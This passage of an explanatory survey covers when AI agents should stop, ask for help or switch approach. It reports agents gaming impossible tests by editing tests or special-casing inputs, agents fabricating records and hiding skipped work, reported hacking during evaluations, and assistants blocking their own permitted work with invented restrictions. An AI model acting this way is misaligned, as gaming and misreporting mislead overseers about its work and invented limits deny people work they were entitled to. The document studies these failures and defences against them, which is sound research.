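Unlike Kosoy's result, this one allows infinitely many states, so the agent doesn't have to see the same state twice. But its guarantee is weaker, because the agent is only sure to approach its mentor's performance, while Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance even with a mediocre advisor.

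### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst plausible case. The agent considers a countable, possibly infinite, set of world models and updates their probabilities as it learns. To choose a plan, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then values each plan by the lowest reward that plan would earn under any of those models.

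To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities. It calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both models were true. If that exceeds the value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

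Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one the designer did not describe or think of.

In the proof, every model of the world has a twin that agrees with it until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the two. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the true model's twin under consideration, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or ask the mentor.

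The required level of pessimism can be very high. Suppose the agent starts by giving the true model a 1% probability and its twin a tenth of that. If the agent considers models that cover 99.99% of its belief, the chance that it never causes the event first is at least 90%. If they cover only 95%, the theorem guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make the early decisions, so that the agent starts with more confidence in the true model. If that confidence reached 50%, the guaranteed 90% would rise to 99.8%.

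The pessimistic agent can improve on its mentor's choices. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads always gives twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But it is wary of every unprecedented event, good or bad, so a billing agent like this might refuse to be the first to try a good repair.

This result is about an idealized agent, and nobody could do the calculations for a realistic set of models. The theorem about performance doesn't establish how long the agent takes to match its mentor. It also compares the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent is, so an agent that had already fallen into a trap could still satisfy it. The theorem about unprecedented events provides the protection against traps, but only if the mentor doesn't cause the catastrophe either.

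### Asking before anything has failed

These agents can make irreversible mistakes, so they ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar rather than waiting for a failure. Kosoy's agent asks when its hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do. Plaut and colleagues' agents ask when they have seen nothing similar before, and Cohen and Hutter's agent asks when its plans look poor in the worst plausible case.

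The billing agent has reason to change its strategy after ten of its patches fail in a test copy. It also has reason to ask for help before its first deletion from the live database, even if its last 1,000 actions all succeeded. Those successes are evidence about situations like the ones they occurred in, which may have little in common with deleting live records.

A harness can apply this idea without an elaborate model of the world. It can record which irreversible actions a person has chosen or approved, and in what circumstances, then make the agent stop and ask before any irreversible action that doesn't closely resemble a recorded case. This is less strict than requiring the agent to ask before every irreversible action, because the agent doesn't have to ask again about near-repeats.

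### The mentor has to be competent and available

If the mentor has a 90% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, an agent with no regret relative to that mentor has a 90% chance too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

In Kosoy's design, an agent may repeat a dangerous action after seeing its advisor take it once. When the advisor takes an action in some state, the agent rules out every hypothesis under which the advisor would never take that action there. The remaining hypotheses all allow the action in that state, so the agent may repeat it without asking. If the action has a 1% chance of causing disaster each time, the advisor will probably take it once without harm, but an agent that repeats it 100 times has a 63% chance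 of disaster.

The mentor in these models also chooses the action itself, rather than judging one the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may not recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. An engineer who would never write a dangerous 200-line database script might still approve one that the agent wrote. An agent is therefore closer to the conditions of the theorems when it asks "what would you do here?" than when it asks "may I run this?"

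*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies an agent that can learn to correct an expert's answers. Its regret bound includes separate terms for estimating the risk of proceeding without an answer, estimating the risk after receiving one, and learning how to respond to the answers. The terms for the risk after receiving an answer depend on the number of answers received instead of the total number of rounds. Allowing for expert error is more realistic than assuming a perfect expert, but the agent can learn to correct the expert only if it survives the wrong answers it receives along the way.

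The theorems on catastrophe all assume a mentor who answers immediately, as often as the agent asks, though a real overseer may be busy or asleep. They also don't count the mentor's time toward regret.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues require the agent to calculate the distance from its current situation to the nearest relevant one in its past, though it doesn't have to know which features matter or how large *L* is. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this ability amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

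They use X-rays to illustrate the difficulty. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would have to treat them as very different. The billing agent might delete a table from a test database and then propose the same command for the live one. The two commands could differ by a single word, so the second would count as familiar under a measure based on their text.

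Treating a new situation as familiar is the dangerous error, because the agent acts alone when it should ask. Treating a familiar situation as new wastes the mentor's time. A designer can reduce the danger by adding features that describe an action's consequences, such as whether a backup exists, how many customers the action affects and whether anyone can reverse it.

Local generalization can be dropped only if another assumption replaces it. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor follows a simple rule and the situations are well spread out. The agent would then have to avoid every mistake, because one wrong action in a situation that looks safe could be fatal.

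### How long the guarantees take

The theorems describe what happens as the number of steps grows without limit, and the benefits can take an extremely long time to appear. The agent asks more questions when it needs more features (dimensions) to describe a situation, because the situation can then be unfamiliar in more ways. This table shows how many steps it takes under each of the two bounds for questions to fall to 10% of all steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

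| Features | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10 billion | 1 million |
| 5 | 10²² | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 10⁴² | 10²² |

With ten features, a million agents each taking one step per second would need about 300 million years to take 10²² steps. The billing agent's situation includes a whole program and its data, so it surely has more than ten relevant features.

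Even with one feature, the safety guarantee can take longer to become useful than you would expect from the number of questions. Suppose *L* and the VC dimension are both 1. Over 10,000 steps, the 2025 analysis allows about 70 wrong predictions, each adding at most 1 percentage point of risk, so the bound on total risk is about 70%, which is too high to be useful. Over 100 million steps, it allows about 1,400 wrong predictions, but each adds at most 0.01 points, so the total is at most about 14%. By then the agent would have asked about a million questions.

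Kosoy's bound has a similar problem. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and ten actions, the advisor takes a best action at least 10% of the time, and a recoverable error loses about one round's reward. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is as low as 1, the bound on average loss falls below 10% of the maximum reward only when the horizon reaches about a trillion rounds.

These are worst-case limits, so an agent may do much better in practice. Most billing bugs probably resemble earlier ones, so the agent wouldn't have to explore every combination of features. Plaut and colleagues also expect that giving the agent the mentor's past decisions at the start could improve the bounds significantly. For now, the theorems are better evidence about which rules can work in principle than about how safe any particular agent is.

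### When there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. In each round, the agent either follows an existing policy or does nothing, which always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in a typical situation, and its reward changes gradually as situations become less typical.

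Even one careless attempt can provably have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the situation's distance from the typical one, and the distance is 2 with a probability of ½, 4 with a probability of ¼, 8 with a probability of ⅛, and so on. The possible losses are then 1, 3, 7 and so on. They grow so quickly that the expected loss is infinite, although half of all attempts lose only 1. An agent that tries the policy first in every situation exposes itself to that loss.

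Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore sets a boundary around the typical situation and abstains outside it. Inside the boundary, it follows the policy unless the results so far show that doing so is harmful in that kind of situation. Failures count as evidence again because the agent has already limited how much harm each one can do. If situations come from a fixed distribution, the agent's regret is sublinear, although the regret bound again grows very quickly with the number of features.

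Caution can't help if every situation is far from the typical one. The policy might earn 1 every time or lose an enormous amount on the first attempt, and the agent can't learn which by abstaining, because it never sees what the policy would have earned. If it always abstains, it may miss every gain, but trying the policy even once may lose as much as all those gains combined.

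## Whether agents act on the failures they notice

An agent may recognize a failure and carry on anyway. Researchers can find out whether this happens only by separately recording how the agent interprets each result and what it does next.

Zhang and colleagues did this with a search tool they made fail on purpose. They gave agents questions from HotpotQA, each with its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. The agent could take up to eight actions, each a search, a keyword lookup or a submitted answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's library.

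The tool behaved in one of six ways. It could work throughout or fail throughout. It could fail for the first one, two or three results and then recover, or it could work twice and then fail for good.

To learn what the agent thought of a result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy for a one-word verdict, "useful" or "useless". The agent never saw this exchange again, so in most of the tests the question couldn't influence its next action.

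### Accurate judgments that changed nothing

Wherever the researchers recorded agents' judgments of a failing tool's results, the agents called them useless 97–100% of the time. Four of the five models checked also called a relevant paragraph useful at least 77% of the time when they first retrieved it, so those four weren't just calling everything useless.

Yet after five such verdicts in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right (40%), because it often knew enough to answer from memory. Without being forced, it answered one of the 284 and searched until its budget ran out on 282.

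Three small models estimated their chance of success if they continued searching and if they answered at once, but these estimates didn't explain why they kept searching. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favored answering immediately at 595 points, but it did so at only 32. The small models would have done better by stopping, too. After five useless results, answering succeeded 15–17% of the time and continuing succeeded at most 7%.

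### Comparing agents at the same step

Knowing when an agent stopped isn't enough to tell why it stopped. An agent that always answers on its sixth action will often do so after a long run of failures, so it will look as though it stopped because of them. The researchers' first measure had this flaw. It compared the chance of answering after four or five failures with the chance after one or two, and a simulated agent that followed only a clock scored 50 percentage points.

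Their better measure is the difference in how likely an agent is to stop at the same step after different histories. Suppose an agent has seen four results. In one run, it judged all four useless. In another, it judged the second useful and the last two useless. The latest result was useless in both runs, but the current streak of useless results is four in the first and two in the second. An agent that adds up its judgments should be more likely to stop in the first run, while one that follows a clock or a deadline is equally likely to stop in either.

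A negative difference means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful earlier. That can be sensible, so a negative difference alone doesn't prove that the agent ignores failures. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of useless results separately from that of earlier useful ones. Each further useless result lowered the small models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

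The table gives the same-step difference for four open models, unaided and with each remedy the researchers tried.

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11 | −2 | −6 | −7 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −16 | −19 | −32 | +1 |
| Stated budget | −18 | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| Stopping rule in the prompt | −31 | +9 | −18 | +8 |
| Price per search | −18 | −17 | −19 | +9 |
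| Running count shown | −24 | −14 | −15 | not tested |
| Rule enforced by the harness | +33 | +37 | +33 | +33 |

*Chance of answering after only useless results, minus the chance after a mixed record of the same length, in percentage points.*

### Why telling the agent more didn't work

The original prompt didn't mention the budget or say that a missing answer counted as wrong, so continuing to search might have been reasonable. The remedies tested this possibility and several others.

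Letting models answer from memory barely changed how two of the small models behaved. It made Qwen3-8B answer earlier, but at the wrong times. On questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

When the prompt stated the budget and counted down the remaining actions, the small models mostly answered on the last one. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They made roughly twice as many calls to a broken tool and got no more questions right.

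The researchers also wrote the rule into the prompt, telling the agent to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, and the other two models often answered early regardless of what they had seen. When the researchers deducted 0.05 points per search and awarded 1 point for a correct answer, the small models still answered at the deadline.

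A reasoning mode, which lets the model think at length before acting, made Qwen3-32B quicker to give up on a failing tool but no better at judging when to do so. When the tool never recovered, the model answered 97% of questions, up from 11% without reasoning. But when the tool was set to recover after two failures, the model answered before getting any real result 47% of the time.

In the most informative of these tests, the harness wrote the agent's latest verdict and its running count of consecutive useless results into the conversation, then prompted the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The three small models still didn't stop based on the count, even though they no longer had to remember anything, so forgetting or miscounting can't fully explain their failure to act on it.

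Under the enforced rule, the harness removes the search actions after five useless verdicts in a row, so the agent can only answer. The large positive differences in the table follow almost automatically from this design, so they are not evidence that the rule helps. Better evidence is that average success across the six conditions rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and that doubling the budget didn't change when the agents stopped.

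Part of this gain came from answering at all. Llama-3.1-8B got 26% of questions right unaided and 33% with the enforced rule. When the harness labeled results useless at random, but as often as the model usually did, the model got 30%. The model's own verdicts also weren't essential, since a crude check of how many words each result shared with the question gave 33% too.

The enforced rule didn't always produce the most correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 66% right when the prompt stated a price per search and 61% with the enforced rule, although formatting errors slightly lowered the second figure. With the price stated, it answered nearly every question, regardless of the evidence. That works well when a wrong guess is no worse than no answer, as was the case here, but a billing agent that guesses can send out wrong invoices.

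### A partial exception, and some limits

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had worked at first. With a dead tool, it answered 69 of 100 questions. The enforced rule took effect on 65 of the 100, and the unaided model had used up its whole budget on 29 of those 65. The rule raised the model's success rate with a dead tool from 40% to 51%, but the average gain across all six conditions was too small to distinguish from chance.

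This suggests that stronger models may need less help, though the evidence comes from one model on 100 questions. Most of the others were small open models, and even Sonnet 5 ran without its reasoning mode.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the main tests on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, with similar results. They caution that they chose the threshold of five for tools that recover after at most three failures. When the tool recovered after five, the rule made agents give up just before it did, and success fell from 41% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 43% to 29% for Qwen3-32B. The failures were also artificial. Real tools return stale or partial results, which are harder to recognize. When the failed results were paragraphs that were on topic but irrelevant to the question, agents called 84–97% of them useless but still seldom stopped.

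### Sunk costs

People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's o4-mini does the same, using a management exercise first designed for people.

In the exercise, the model plays a financial executive who gives $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, it has another $20 million to divide between them. In the original experiment, people favored a failing division most when they had chosen it themselves. When the first investment had gone badly, o4-mini gave the same division $4.7 million if o4-mini had chosen it and $5.2 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave about $14 million in both cases. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never supported a vice president who wanted to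 reinvest in a failing division.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy had the final say and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were peers who decided jointly.

These two figures may be unreliable. The paper also lists the average share of the money that went to one division, and for each group this share is identical to the escalation rate. The two shares imply an overall average of about 73%, but the paper gives 48.7%. Either at least one of the figures is wrong or the columns are mislabeled.

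In a last experiment, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, owned stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. It gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. But the prompt gave the character these reasons to protect the division, so o4-mini may have portrayed a biased executive without having that bias in its own work.

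The 6,500 trials measure o4-mini's behavior in these scenes very precisely. They can't show what other models do, or what o4-mini does after writing three bad patches of its own. The study's most useful result is that the same model can show escalation in one setting but not in another, so a designer can't test an agent alone and assume that a team of copies will behave the same way.

### Cheating when the task is impossible

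Some agents cheat instead of stopping. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, one test might require a function's error message to contain one name, while the next requires a different name for the same error. No program can follow the instructions and pass the tests, so an agent that passes must have cheated. The prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and never to edit the tests.

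GPT-5 nevertheless passed 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests that came from SWE-bench, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half. Some models rewrote the tests. Others recognized the exact input a test used and returned the value needed to pass, or wrote programs that counted the test's calls and gave a different answer on the second one. Another method was to return an object that compares as equal to anything. The billing agent could do something similar by printing the expected date only on the invoice that the test checks.

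In some cases, an agent may innocently take a strange test as the better guide to what the user wants, because programmers often leave requirements out of the written description and put them only in the tests. But the instructions said that the description took priority, and such a misunderstanding can't excuse an agent that edits tests after being told not to.

Failure made cheating somewhat more common. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. Their success on the ordinary versions of the tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%, so forbidding retries would prevent some honest successes.

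The most encouraging result came when Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run immediately by submitting a short phrase that flagged the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while their performance on tasks that were possible dropped only slightly. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

Permission to stop did little good in the search experiments, seemingly because the evidence of failure there built up gradually. An agent can see that a test contradicts its instructions as soon as it reads the test, so it only needs an acceptable way to stop. With a dead search tool, the agent also has to decide when it has seen enough failures in a row. An exit option may therefore be enough for obvious obstacles, while a harness that counts failures is more useful when the evidence builds up slowly.

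Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also hurt honest performance. Making the tests read-only worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing them, but couldn't stop a program from recognizing a test's input. Models that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheats on short programming problems, but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

These models date from 2025, but the danger remains. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during internal evaluations, and called a powerful agent with ample time, money and an impossible task "a recipe for disaster". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways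 the company's existing tests had not caught.

### Making up what is missing

An agent that can't find a record may invent one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, describes the company's adversarial audits, in which auditors try to provoke bad behavior. Neely (2026) writes in *Give your agent a job it cannot finish* that OpenAI reported these audits had found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Neely doesn't say how often this happened.

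In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that agents asked to review a set of files skipped some in two-thirds of runs, and didn't tell the user in about four out of five of those runs.

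Fabrication undermines a stopping rule more than ordinary persistence does. The harness can count the billing agent's repeated failures, but if the agent invents a missing exchange of invoices with a customer and carries on, the harness records a success. This improves the agent's track record, so people trust it more. A harness can prevent or detect some fabrication by denying the agent write access to source records and comparing them with a copy after the run.

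### Waiting for conditions nobody set

Agents can also stop when nothing prevents them from going on. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with simulated personal assistants. Each assistant looked after someone's affairs for 60 days and had to find problems in the records, such as a premium that the insurer lists as unpaid although the bank has a receipt, and resolve each one before a deadline. The researchers ran six systems three times each on 192 problems.

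The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 62% of them, and the worst, Grok 4.6, solved 24%. In about half of all failures, the assistant had obtained the main facts in time.

The researchers sorted 1,936 failures by their main cause. In 21.3%, the assistant didn't take or adjust an available action. In 18.9%, it held back because of a restriction it had invented. Invented restrictions ranged from 2% of failures for GPT-6 Astra to 30% for Qwen3.8-Max. Astra's figure may be low partly because it used a different harness, or because reviewers couldn't assign a cause to 39% of its failures.

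In one case, Qwen created such a restriction by treating its own guess as a rule. On day 19, it asked for a rent review and was told that the evidence didn't match the procedure. It guessed that a second record was missing and saved a note to retry once that record arrived. On day 24, it reported that it was still waiting, though nobody had ever asked for a second record. Qwen was able to wait and retry, since on another matter in the same run it correctly waited a day for a real quota to reset and then tried again.

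Like the pessimistic investor in Ba's model, an assistant that never tries again gets no evidence that it is wrong. Memory makes this worse, because the next day's session starts from a note that records its guess as a fact.

The researchers tested how strongly a false note affects behavior by giving Qwen3-Max one that wrongly banned it from contacting anyone. The model made a permitted inquiry in only 5 of 60 trials. When the note was reworded without changing its meaning, the model inquired in 8 of 60. When the note was corrected to say that the model could ask questions but not make commitments, it inquired in all 60. In another 360 trials, the ban on contact was real and the model never broke it, so correcting a false restriction didn't lead it to ignore true ones. Because the researchers wrote the false note themselves, the experiment measures the harm a false restriction does, not how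 often agents invent one.

Clearer error messages may help prevent these guesses. The rejection Qwen received didn't include instructions for fixing the request. In 99 cases where the rejection included the name of the field to correct and the source to use, the assistants always sent an acceptable correction before the deadline, and 91 of those cases ended in success.

The same assistant can also stop too soon on one matter and too late on another. On day 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to ask about two overlapping appointments, but the contact was unavailable. The contact was back by day 15, with a week left before the deadline, but Gemini never asked again. In another run, it completed a task on day 6, received confirmation on day 7, and then tried to do the task again on days 7, 9 and 13. Making this assistant more persistent would help with the appointments but make the repetition worse. It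 needs a better record of which matters are open, what is blocking each one, and whether it is still blocked.

### Giving way to unfounded objections

A user's objection is also evidence of failure, but it can be wrong. Suppose the billing agent is 90% sure that its patch is good, and users object to 60% of bad patches and 10% of good ones. An objection is six times as likely for a bad patch as for a good one, so the agent's confidence in the patch should fall to 60%. That is a strong reason to check the patch again, but not to throw it away. If the user repeats the objection without giving a new reason, the agent learns little more.

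Even so, models often change their answers when challenged. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged the answers of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to mathematical and medical questions. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of all cases, and from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44%. Yielding did more good than harm overall, but mainly because the challengers argued for the right answer whenever the model was wrong, which a mistaken user would not do. The 15% is a share of all cases, including those where the model started out wrong, so the models must have abandoned correct answers at a higher rate than that. They did so most often when the objection cited a source. These models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

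A faulty test, like an unfounded objection, can lead an agent to abandon correct work. One version of *ImpossibleBench* changes a single expected value in the tests, so a program that follows the instructions fails one test and passes the rest. GPT-5 passed the faulty test in 76% of the tasks taken from SWE-bench. It would have done better to keep the correct program and report the test.

An agent that resists every objection is no better, since most failed tests and many complaints are justified. An agent needs a check that doesn't depend on its own opinion or the user's. If a customer says an invoice still shows the wrong date, the billing agent can open that invoice, compare its date with the one on the original order, and change the patch only if the two differ.

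## Training an agent to stop, switch or ask at the right time

Developers don't want an agent to carry on regardless after it notices its failures. Several have published what they want it to do instead, but the usual way of training agents rewards different behavior.

### What developers ask for

In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic asks its model Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude can't see a way to do a task as specified, Anthropic would rather it say so than get around a safeguard. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Anthropic also wants Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime, such as making choices that are easy to reverse.

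On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its GPT models should behave. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), reports that under the new version GPT must accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. It must follow instructions from authorized people to pause or stop, may not hide relevant information from them, and should raise any disagreement through proper channels. No instruction in a conversation can override this principle.

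Under the Spec, GPT should also state its assumption or ask a question when something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed.

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The invoice example seems open to that objection, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. By contrast, when the billing agent's fourth patch fails, no single fact shows that it should stop.

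Under Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a model should fail a task rather than break a rule. This matters most after repeated failures, when the only patch that still seems likely to pass may be one that tampers with the tests. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft intends the draft to guide its model development from 2027, so the draft can't have shaped today's models.

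Publishing guidance doesn't make models follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Training has to provide the good judgment that OpenAI, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says it wants models to use when their instructions don't cover a situation.

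### Why ordinary rewards discourage asking

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. A common reward for coding is 1 if the final tests pass and 0 if they don't. An agent that asks for help instead of finishing also gets 0, while an attempt with a 2% chance of success gets 0.02 on average. Training therefore teaches the agent to keep trying, even when it doubts it will succeed.

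An agent learns nothing from this reward on an impossible task. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If the agent stops immediately in one attempt and keeps trying for an hour in another, both score 0, so neither is reinforced over the other.

A designer can change this by penalizing failure and giving a small reward for asking. Suppose success earns 1, failure loses 1 and asking earns 0.3. An agent with a chance *p* of success earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, by trying. That exceeds 0.3 only if *p* is above 65%, so below that the agent should ask. This is the earlier cost threshold, restated in terms of rewards. Each extra 0.1 for asking raises the threshold by five percentage points.

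To learn this policy, the agent must be able to tell promising situations from hopeless ones, though it doesn't need to state a probability. If it can't tell them apart, it will learn to do the same thing every time. If its average success rate is 60%, trying earns it an average of 0.2, so it will learn to always ask. At 70%, trying earns it 0.4, so it will learn never to ask.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that says it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 75%, a wrong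 answer loses 3 points, so a guess that is 75% likely to be right scores zero on average, the same as "I don't know". They want developers to rescore the main benchmarks this way, because adding another test of honesty won't change much while the well-known rankings still reward guessing.

Stating the target could also let the same agent learn to be cautious with a live customer database and bold with a test copy, instead of applying one level of caution to everything.

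An exam question needs one decision, but the billing agent decides again after every patch. If asking earns a reward of 0.3 whether the agent has made three failed patches or thirty, the agent has little reason to ask early. Subtracting a small penalty for each attempt gives it a reason. Zhang and colleagues' small search agents ignored a penalty described only in the prompt. A penalty applied in training works differently because it affects which behavior the training reinforces, even if the model never reads about it.

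### Paying for accurate confidence

Another approach is to reward the agent for knowing how likely it is to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues have a model give an answer together with its confidence *q*, and then pay

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term pays for being right, and the second deducts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome.

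The model does best by stating its true probability of being right, *p*. It is right with probability *p*, when the deduction is (1 − *q*)², and otherwise the deduction is *q*². The average deduction is therefore *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Subtracting this from *p*, the average of the first term, leaves an average reward of

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

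The second part is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only about 0.24 if it states 95%. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model still gets the highest average reward by giving the answer it estimates is most likely to be right.

Small changes to the formula can make it reward the wrong behavior. If the deduction were the plain gap instead of its square, the same model would lose 0.48 on average by stating 60% and only 0.40 by stating 100%, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence. Doubling the squared deduction can reward deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then average −0.12 even if it reported its confidence honestly, but it would earn exactly 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0%. A designer therefore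 can't make an agent more cautious just by increasing the deduction.

Damani and colleagues found that their reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions the model had not trained on. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

Their tests used questions with a single final answer, which is an easier setting than a long run. Hathidara's results suggest that in long runs, such rewards are more useful for teaching an agent to decide at the start whether to hand over a task than to decide when to give up on an approach.

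An agent can also have accurate confidence and still act badly. The search agents, for example, called result after result useless but kept searching. Either training has to reward the decision to stop, switch or ask, or the harness has to apply a threshold to the agent's stated confidence.

### Practicing with broken tools

An agent trained only with working tools gets no practice handling broken ones. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop while deliberately breaking the tools. Some faults were visible, such as timeouts and rejected credentials. Others were silent, meaning the tool returned stale, partial or false data with no sign of a problem.

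The researchers also controlled which response each fault required. In one kind of task, the original route still worked, so the agent could succeed by retrying. In another, they blocked one tool for the whole task, and the agent had to find a different one that did the same job. In the third, they blocked every route, and the right response was to stop and escalate. This matters for training because an agent facing purely random faults can retry mindlessly, get lucky and earn a reward for it.

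The agent earned 1 for completing a task, minus 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, with this deduction capped at 70% of the reward. For an incomplete task, it earned up to 0.3, in proportion to how many of the required actions it had taken. Repetition reduced either reward, and four or more identical calls reduced it to zero. An agent that completed a task in 22 steps therefore earned 0.8, and one that took three of four required actions without finishing earned about 0.23.

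They paired this with a written memory for the agent that listed alternative tools, estimates of how often runs had recovered from each kind of error, and rules for retrying, checking and escalating. Without such help, the untrained model recovered too rarely to give reinforcement learning much to reinforce. The table shows the share of 402 new tasks that the main model, Qwen3-4B, completed.

| Version | Working tools | Faulty tools | Faulty tools, with extra alternatives |
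|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Original model with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained model without memory | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained model with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training alone raised the completion rate with faulty tools by about six points, but the memory raised it by almost 17 without any training. When the memory's estimates stayed fixed, most of its benefit came from the rules and the list of alternatives rather than the estimates. The training also transferred poorly. Without a memory for the new area, the trained model gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use. Each trained model came from a single training run, so repeating the training might give somewhat different figures.

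The experiment is much better evidence about retrying and switching than about stopping. Chen and colleagues gave no extra reward for stopping correctly on impossible tasks, because they feared the agent would learn to quit early. On those tasks, an agent that stopped promptly got no more reward than one that kept trying different calls. The instruction to stop came from written rules in the memory, and the researchers don't claim that the model learned it.

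Their fear was reasonable. Suppose a third of the tasks are impossible and a correct stop earns 1, the same as a completed task. The original model completed about 20% of the solvable tasks when its tools were faulty. Ignoring partial credit, it would earn about 0.13 per task by always trying and 0.33 by always quitting at once, so training would teach it to quit. If a correct stop earned 0.3, quitting at once would earn only 0.10, and the agent would do best to try first and stop when it ran out of routes. The designer could also reward a stop only if the agent had first tried every route that might have worked, which a simulator can easily check.

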